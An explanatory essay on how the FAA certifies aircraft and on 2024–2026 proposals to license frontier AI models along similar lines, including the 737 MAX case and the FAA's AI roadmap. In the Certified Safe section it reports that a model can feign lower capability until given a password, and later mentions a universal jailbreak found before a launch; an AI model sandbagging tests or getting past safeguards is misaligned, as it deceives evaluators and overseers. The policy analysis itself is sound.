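# Aviation safety assurance and the FAA as a model for governing advanced AI

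## How an aircraft is certified as safe

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and must approve any new airliner design before planes of that design can carry passengers there. Airline travel under this system has become extremely safe. Could the same method work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models?

Most of the effort in certifying an aircraft goes into safety assurance rather than the approval itself. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses "safety assurance" to mean all the activities and documents that together justify the claim that a system's risks are acceptable.

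### From application to airline service

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new twin-engine jet with 150 seats. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* places any airplane with more than one engine and more than 19 seats in the transport category, so the jet has to meet the design rules for that category, known as Part 25. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval process into seven phases.

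The manufacturer first describes the aircraft to the FAA and applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes a first estimate of the risks. The two sides then settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules and special conditions that the manufacturer must show the design meets. Special conditions apply to novel features that the existing rules do not cover. The FAA can also grant exemptions, or accept an unusual feature that gives an equivalent level of safety.

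For each rule, the manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which may be a flight test, an engineering analysis, an inspection or a simulation. Before the manufacturer produces the evidence, the FAA decides whether that kind of evidence would be technically sound, so both sides know what would count as a pass.

The manufacturer builds prototypes while FAA inspectors audit its factory. The inspectors check that each prototype matches the drawings, since testing one that doesn't match would prove little about the design. The prototypes then go through ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer has to correct any problems that arise.

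The FAA delegates some of this checking to employees of the manufacturer, called designees, who are authorised to make compliance findings on its behalf. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that European agencies charge applicants for oversight, while the FAA charges nothing and relies on designees. Designees can know their own systems better than any outside reviewer could, but they are paid by the company whose work they judge.

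Once the FAA has verified every item on the certification basis, it issues the type certificate, which covers only the design. To manufacture in volume, the company needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its quality system can produce aircraft that match the approved design. The handbook *Airworthiness* explains that each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may operate.

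According to Rushby, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, not software on its own, because it has learned from experience that many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact in unexpected ways.

Continued operational safety is the monitoring, reporting and mandatory correction that follow once an approved aircraft is in service. If the FAA finds a dangerous flaw in a design already flying, it can order every operator of that type to inspect or repair it. Some duties come from the manufacturer's original safety analysis. If that analysis assumes that mechanics will find a hidden fault within a certain number of hours, the check becomes a binding condition of the type certificate under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's main guidance on how aircraft systems may fail. If the design later changes, the manufacturer must at least assess whether the original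 analysis still holds.

Regulators also learn from mistakes that caused no harm. Non-punitive incident reporting lets pilots, controllers and mechanics disclose their own errors in confidence, and in return the FAA waives most penalties for unintentional violations. Accident investigation belongs to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the NTSB as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB is free to blame the FAA for an accident because it does not approve aircraft itself.

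### Sorting failures by the harm they could cause

Many Part 25 rules cover a single item, such as brakes or emergency lighting, but Section 25.1309 applies to almost any system on the airplane. To comply with it, engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list each system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't. Rushby points out that incorrect or unintended operation is often more serious than losing the function.

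The FAA sorts the possible effects of a failure, which it calls failure conditions, into five classes by severity. The lowest class, no safety effect, includes the loss of in-flight entertainment. A minor condition might require the crew to make a routine change to the flight plan. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. The FAA puts the loss of a failure warning in this class unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A hazardous condition may kill a few people or leave the crew too overloaded to work reliably. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

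The class limits how often the failure condition may occur. It also determines a component's design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the component. For software, the levels are spelled out in DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The table gives the number of objectives at each level, as counted in *Beyond Tradition* (2023), with the number that concern verification in brackets. Level E has none, as *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) notes in a study of the standard for NASA and the FAA.

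| Failure condition | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10^-9 or less | A | 71 (43) |
| Hazardous | about 10^-7 or less | B | 69 (41) |
| Major | about 10^-5 or less | C | 62 (34) |
| Minor | about 10^-3 or less, with no calculation required | D | 26 (9) |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 |

The probability in the top row, less than once in a billion hours, applies to a failure condition of a system, such as the loss of all flight control. The software inside that system is assigned a level of rigour but no failure probability, so the row does not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

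According to the FAA, the figure of 10^-9 comes from rough estimates British regulators made in the 1960s while working on the supersonic Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which left 10^-7 per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one 10^-9 per hour.

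Rushby derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 hours, so a hundred failure conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, would produce about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet. Modern types sell in the thousands, and a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about ten catastrophes if every condition were exactly at its limit.

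So the number alone is not enough to establish that an aircraft is safe. The FAA calls it an aid to engineering judgment and says it is not a target for the accident rate. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The calculation leaves out pilots' mistakes because the FAA does not think anyone can yet put reliable numbers on them.

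### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

Why not simply fly the aircraft until the numbers are convincing? Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it survives n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

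(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A test of 1,000 hours without a failure supports a claim of no better than about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) counted over 22,000 certified jets in the world's fleet. If each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same system on board, the fleet would need about 45 years without a single failure. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service and that nobody changes the system during testing.

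For hardware, engineers estimate the rate of very rare failures by multiplying the probabilities of more common faults. In an example from the FAA, a catastrophe requires two independent faults, a hidden one that is present one time in a thousand and another that occurs once in a million flight hours. The combined rate is 10^-9 per hour. The one-in-a-million rate can be confirmed with about 3 million failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft fly in a year. The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent, so manufacturers have to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tire or a common design error, that could produce both at once.

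Adding a backup computer does not protect against software mistakes if both computers run the same program, because both contain the same mistakes and are liable to fail at the same moment. Testers also cannot try every case. The FAA acknowledges that in a complex system they may be unable even to determine all the possible states.

Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how people designed the system, an approach the FAA calls development assurance. For software, the DO-178C objectives require plans, reviews, records of every version, and documentation that traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People other than the developers must do some of the checks.

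One Level A objective requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a warning that should sound when the airplane is low and its wheels are up, this takes three tests. Testers must write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. According to Rushby, the purpose is to test the code thoroughly, force the requirements to be as detailed as the code, and expose code that no requirement called for. All of this assumes that a designer can explain every part of the system, which does not hold for machine learning.

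There is a puzzle here, and Rushby is candid about it. The objectives all concern correctness, and higher levels just demand more of them. How does more evidence of correctness become a lower rate of failure? His answer is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the risk, so

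P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails, to 1. The first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, would then have to be about 10^-9, and Rushby does not believe that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, achieved this. From known incidents, he suspects that recent software truly failed at a rate of around 10^-7 per hour, or worse. If extensive flight testing keeps the second factor below 10^-3, then Level A software has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. This rough estimate is five orders of magnitude higher than the figure the formal scheme seems to need.

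There is little direct evidence of how well DO-178B works. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, or on whether defect rates differ between levels. The one comparison it cites, by Andy German, found no significant difference in anomalies between Levels A and B. But in 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, and the 2014 paper likewise identified no airliner lost that way, though both predate the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

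When software did contribute to accidents and incidents, it had usually done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. This happened when a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. DO-178C offers limited protection against wrong requirements because, as Holloway and Graydon observe, it takes the system requirements from a separate safety process and depends on them being right.

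### The accident record

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models the way the FAA approves aircraft, counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. Then, on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

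The NTSB blamed the Washington midair collision on failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The jet's type certificate had little to do with the accident. The factors listed in Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* include a helicopter route too close to the runway approach, faulty altimeter readings in the helicopter and overworked controllers. The jet also lacked a receiver that could have warned its crew earlier.

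If a certified airplane can crash for reasons outside its design, then the good years cannot be credited to certification alone either. Worldwide figures from the airlines' trade association bear this out. Carriers that had passed its operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* aside, and

 other carriers had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). Both groups fly airplanes that regulators have certified, so much of the gap probably comes from how airlines train, maintain and operate. The Airbus figures count only fatal accidents and sort them by generation of aircraft, and they show that design matters as well: the newest generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025, about a third of the rate for the generation before. Airbus itself credits regulation, safety culture and training alongside technology.

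Certification has sometimes failed. After the crashes of USAir flight 427, TWA flight 800, Alaska Airlines flight 261 and American Airlines flight 587, investigators questioned how the FAA had established that critical systems met its standards. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) proposed improvements to the process. The system improves partly because the board can make such proposals in public.

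Rushby also describes some advantages that regulators didn't create. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most of them have done it for a long time. Passenger aircraft resemble one another closely, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a committee that took nearly seven years to produce DO-178C could still keep up with new designs.

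## Proposals to approve AI models as aircraft are approved

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, each told the US Senate that they supported licensing for powerful AI models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an oversight body that would license developers on condition that they test models before release and report harmful incidents.

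### A design with five gates

In 2024, *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure modeled closely on FAA type certification. It is a design for approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. The regulator would be a new Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy.

The developer first reports how much computation it plans to use for training. Only models that need more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, continue through the approval process. No model had exceeded that threshold when the proposal came out.

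The developer then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model, the training data and the security of the data centres, and predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training. The regulator bases the required precautions on these predictions. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary precautions and underestimating them risks a pause. The FAA does not ask for a forecast like this before a manufacturer builds a prototype. The proposal adds one because a thief could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could misuse it, before anyone applied to release it.

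Training takes months, and the developer tests saved copies of the model along the way. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through and is still improving fast, the regulator could halt the run. During training, the developer and regulator also write the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet, and plan experiments to show that it meets each one. A model meant for the public might have to stay below a set rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. The regulator could also add special conditions, as the FAA did when it wrote 32 for the Airbus A380. For example, if early copies can browse the web unaided, a special condition could require the model to obey website owners' instructions to automated visitors.

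After training, the developer runs the experiments, using methods that draw out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator has full access to the model, watches some of the experiments and repeats others without announcing which. If the model fails, the developer can alter it and redo much of the testing, or ask for approval for a narrower use. A model that passes receives a deployment card listing its permitted uses, and all other uses are illegal. The developer must keep testing the model after release, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

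*Certified Safe* rates five of the obstacles to this scheme "deep", meaning that it needs significant further work before it could succeed.

A developer could cheat by getting one model approved and releasing another, or by quietly using an unapproved model inside the company. Researchers have shown that a model can act less capable than it is until it receives a password, so a regulator's tests might understate what a model can do. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out when an employee defied instructions and told them, which is why the proposal calls for strong whistleblower protection.

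The rules for transport airplanes contain thousands of specific conditions, including one that requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. An AI regulator would have to write a similar list with little experience of large accidents, and separate harms might combine in ways that no item covers. Someone would also have to devise experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each condition.

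The computation threshold also goes out of date. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a dangerous model could soon fall below a fixed threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable but lower it to catch every dangerous model.

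The last of the five is delay, which could lead the United States to lose its lead over China. Planning the tests while the model trains, as proposed, would save time, but it is unclear how much delay would remain.

### Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took up the aviation comparison in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had asked only for transparency because it feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers, as had happened with its own voluntary rules. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that 95% of the effort under a fixed list of requirements was likely to go to items that mattered little, while some of the biggest risks were left out.

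Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse releases.

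Amodei limits the comparison to "the current stage of the exponential". The most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and Amodei thinks they might then need stricter controls. An airliner crash kills at most the people aboard and some on the ground, and investigators can then correct the design. Learning from accidents, as aviation does, would be little use against a threat to humanity as a whole.

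Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. But a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four risks:

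- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate any of the other three.

Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, and could publish its disagreements. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none relies on money from the company it reviews. A government agency might eventually review the reports itself.

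Anthropic presents several options for giving an agency the power to block a model. The agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

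Amodei worries that a government could use such a power to punish companies it dislikes. The framework's possible safeguards include requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy, holding equally capable models to the same standard, giving developers a fast appeal, and forbidding the agency to act on its own judgment of the risk.

That last safeguard would make the agency very different from the FAA, which decides for itself whether a design complies. The framework also lacks the central feature of aircraft approval, because a developer could release a model without waiting for the evaluator's verdict, unless the agency had already barred it. Of the two papers, only *Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation in the full sense.

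Rules like these might mostly protect the companies that ask for them. Anthropic is one of the few developers that can easily afford compliance, and large companies can lobby a regulator in their own interest. *Certified Safe* notes that in other industries, companies that apply frequently tend to get faster approvals and face a smaller burden of proof. It replies that few small companies train models above the threshold, and that subsidies, possibly funded by industry fees, could help those that do.

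That reply is hard to reconcile with the proposal's own forecast that training costs will collapse, since many small companies would then cross a fixed threshold. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests handle this better because they exempt small companies with cheap models, though they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### Who checks the work

Anthropic's scheme would rely heavily on private evaluators, so the record of outside checking matters. Aviation's worst recent experience is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people.

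In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that pushed the nose down when the airplane seemed to be pitching up too far. The software did what its specification required, but the specification let it act on one sensor, and do so repeatedly after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, a problem that more careful coding would not have solved.

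A 2019 *New York Times* article, citing an FAA official, reported that Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work by 2018. This widely quoted figure covers Boeing's work in general, so it does not measure how much the FAA delegated on the MAX. Which work the FAA delegated is more informative than how much. The agency at first kept the review of the flight controls that included MCAS, and later passed it to Boeing's designees.

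The FAA also lacked important information. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. Boeing employees concealed this change from the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed, and the pilots' manuals then left MCAS out. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes, Boeing also did not tell the FAA that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later paid over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge.

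Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their systems, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. The agency still delegates work to manufacturers, and it renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some finished 737 MAX and 787 jets, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

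AI developers may have less reason to cheat than Boeing did. *Certified Safe* points out that they need approval for a new model every year or two, far more often than aircraft makers need it for new designs, so a developer that angers its regulator soon falls behind. But the 737 MAX case also involved a wrong assumption that the regulator never properly examined. An evaluator who reads only the developer's risk report could miss the same kind of mistake, even if everyone is honest.

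So access matters a great deal, and evaluators already have some. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past the model's safeguards on any topic) and published the finding. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models at four companies.

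Two agreements late in 2026 went further. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic would give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic may require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI gave access to more assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Anthropic's terms, at least for METR, look better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in scope. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of more assessors, but a delay could mean that a warning is published after the release it concerns.

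Both arrangements are voluntary, and the company still decides whether to release a model. An FAA designee is less independent because the manufacturer pays their salary, but their findings have legal force.

### What the US government did in 2026

A statute gives the FAA its power to certify aircraft, and the standards are public. If the agency refuses a certificate, it has to give reasons, and the manufacturer can challenge the decision. American AI policy in 2026 has given developers much less legal certainty.

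In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the framework is formally voluntary, a developer would have no official refusal to appeal.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has AI model licensing in practice.

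The export-control action rested on a statute that Congress wrote to control trade, and that statute contains no safety standard for AI models. It also exempts the department from the general law that requires agencies to explain their refusals and lets courts review them. So the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, as the FAA can ground an airplane, but without the procedures that make the FAA's decisions predictable.

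Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a more regular one. According to Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, Senate majority leader John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wants an AI version of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It publishes its rules, issues written decisions and allows appeals, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Making membership in an AI version compulsory would require a statute.

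Gadinis objects that the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official, whom the president can fire. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis would rather have an independent board write the standard and auditors check each company against it, as in accounting.

Gadinis's history shows why government would still be needed. The accountants' international committee, founded in 1973, remained a club for the profession until the SEC refused to recognise its rules without reform. The FAA itself is part of the Department of Transportation, and the president appoints the officials who oversee it. Its published rules and the courts protect manufacturers more than its independence from the president does.

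The most developed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with support from both parties. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on larger companies. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and reports at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

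The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. A federal court in Washington could review it. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk.

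The bill would therefore give approval decisions a statutory basis, stated reasons and an appeal, but its safety standard is weaker than the FAA's. Developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very beneficial model could pass while carrying a substantial risk. The FAA does not relax its limit on catastrophic failures for more useful airplanes. The Commerce Department would fill in the details of the bill's standard later.

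The bill also does not require approval before release. Large developers would have to register, name their owners and contacts, and pay a fee, but they would not have to show that a model is safe. The department could raise the computation threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so a dangerous model below the threshold would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

The bill would also stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Anthropic opposes such preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The bill's threshold is ten times higher than the framework's, which suggests that the bill is weaker.

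The bill is still a long way from becoming law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early November, the administration was still withholding details of the voluntary scheme (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). AI developers have no public rulebook for the government's tests comparable to the rules any manufacturer can look up for a new airliner.

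## What the FAA's own AI roadmap found

The public rulebook for aircraft makers doesn't tell them how to win approval for a system trained on data. Pham (2023) reports in *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* that in spring 2022 a subcommittee of the FAA's research advisers told the agency that industry needed a published, phased roadmap for guidance on AI. Companies could already negotiate with the FAA project by project, but they couldn't tell in advance what evidence would be enough.

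The FAA's roadmap, released in July 2024, covers AI in aircraft and related systems in flight. It leaves out ethics and wider social effects because the agency has authority to regulate only safety, as its chief AI adviser explained (Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Bias still matters where it affects safety. For example, a device that monitors pilots' health has to work for pilots of every ethnicity.

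### The seven principles

Three of the roadmap's seven principles keep AI within the FAA's existing system. The FAA will use its current rules except where they prove inadequate, address only safety, and adopt industry committees' standards where appropriate.

Another principle is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, so software can work as an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. A pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a person would, but software usually fails differently. Personification also blurs who is responsible. In the FAA's view, the designer and the AI developer are responsible unless the law puts the duty on someone else.

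The other three principles are that companies should build up experience one project at a time, start with low-risk uses, and treat systems that keep learning in service separately from those that don't. The FAA already accepts more risk in experimental aircraft and small drones than in airline service. On a small drone, even a system whose failure could cause a loss of control may need only level D, the lowest design assurance level with any objectives.

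### Where the usual evidence breaks down

The roadmap's main technical finding is about traceability, the documented links from each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. A camera system that finds the runway illustrates the problem. The FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, have flight-tested this kind of landing guidance, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. The details of the example below are invented.

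Suppose the system must report the runway's position to within 10 metres from 3 kilometres away. In a conventional design, engineers break this requirement into smaller ones. One module finds straight edges in the picture, another picks out the pair that narrows toward the horizon, and a third calculates the position from the angle between those two edges. Engineers can explain why the three modules together meet the original requirement, and they can trace every line of code to one of them.

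A neural network replaces these modules with one long calculation. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats similar steps through many layers to produce a position. Training adjusts the weights over many example pictures until the network's answers are close to correct. Engineers don't write requirements for individual weights, and they couldn't say what would go wrong if one were 0.41 instead of 0.37.

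In the FAA's analysis, the trained network itself replaces the low-level requirements. Engineers can check that the onboard software multiplies and adds exactly as the network specifies, but they cannot derive the weights from the requirement to find the runway, or show by reasoning that the weights meet it.

Much of ordinary certification still applies. A false runway position is equally dangerous whether a neural network or a conventional program produced it, so engineers can assess the hazard and assign a design assurance level in the usual way. Conventional methods still work for the computer and the code that runs the network, and testers can still fly approaches and measure the errors. The FAA also expects its regulations to be adequate for systems that no longer learn, since they require only that equipment perform its intended function and that any failures have acceptable effects.

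The problem is the guidance on how to show compliance with those regulations. For example, measuring how much of the code the tests exercise reveals little about a neural network. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test can reach 100% coverage because every neuron plays some part in every answer. A photograph of a runway at noon would be enough to pass, but it would tell testers almost nothing about how the network performs in fog.

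Failure analysis has a similar problem. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the consequences of each. But a network can fail without anything being broken, for instance by mistaking a wet, lit highway at dusk for a runway. The FAA concedes that such behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the network, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft. But as with any other system, no practical number of test approaches can demonstrate a very low failure rate.

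### Three properties and a monitor

The FAA has been working with NASA and industry on an alternative called the overarching properties. A manufacturer would argue that its system has three properties, with more rigour where failure would do more harm:

- **Intent:** the stated behaviour of the system is what its users actually need.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the stated behaviour requires, under the conditions it can expect to meet.
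- **Innocuity:** anything the system does beyond its stated behaviour has no unacceptable effects.

For the runway camera, intent would fail if engineers forgot to mention snow. Correctness would fail if the network put a clearly visible runway 50 metres to the left. Innocuity would fail if the network reported a runway where there was only a highway.

The FAA calls innocuity, which means that any behaviour not required of a system is harmless, the largest challenge for AI. With conventional software, reviewers can look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement, then remove it or show that it is harmless. In a neural network, the same weights produce both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, so there is no separate piece to remove. The FAA planned to compile the known types of aberrant behaviour by the end of 2025 so that designers could allow for them.

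A runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the network's output and takes over if the output looks unsafe, could limit the damage. The runway system might compare the network's answer with a satellite position and a map, then disconnect if the answer differs too much from them.

The FAA asks why a monitored system's backup, if it can guarantee safe performance, shouldn't be the main system. Often the backup will be safe but less useful. For example, telling the pilot to abandon a landing avoids relying on a wrong position estimate, but it doesn't land the aircraft. A monitor also needs an independent source of information. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, uses machine learning to navigate where there is no GPS signal. A monitor that relied on GPS would not work there.

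### Why updates need fresh evidence

The FAA uses "learned AI" to mean a system that developers train before it enters service and then leave unchanged. The same input gives the same output, and the version in service is the one they tested. "Learning AI" refers to a system that keeps changing during use.

A manufacturer may collect data from learned AI in service and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can update. Retraining can change every weight, so a version that is better in fog may be worse at night, and the old version's test results don't show that the new one is safe. At the industry panel that Evans describes, Joby's Jean-Guillaume Durand hoped for periodic updates without full recertification, but said regulators and industry had yet to define how that would work.

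AI that keeps learning in operation is even harder to assure because nobody can test each version before it flies. The evidence would have to show that the learning process itself stays safe, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gave research on this a low priority and expected it to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

### What had arrived by December 2026

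The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024. In one, it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss it with the agency early. In the other, it would list points for the agency and applicants to work through. Position papers on particular uses would follow in early 2026. It is unclear how far any of these got. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on September 28, 2026, but it would be empty whether the documents were finished or not yet ready.

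The FAA has made more visible progress on individual projects. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needed only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. After more than a year, Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say this shows that learned systems can be certified under existing processes. However, the FAA approved only a method of showing compliance, which is a step before approving a finished product.

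Collins also deliberately chose a favourable case. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could check its answers against the algorithm's. A runway camera has no such algorithm to check against, so someone has to establish the right answer for every test picture.

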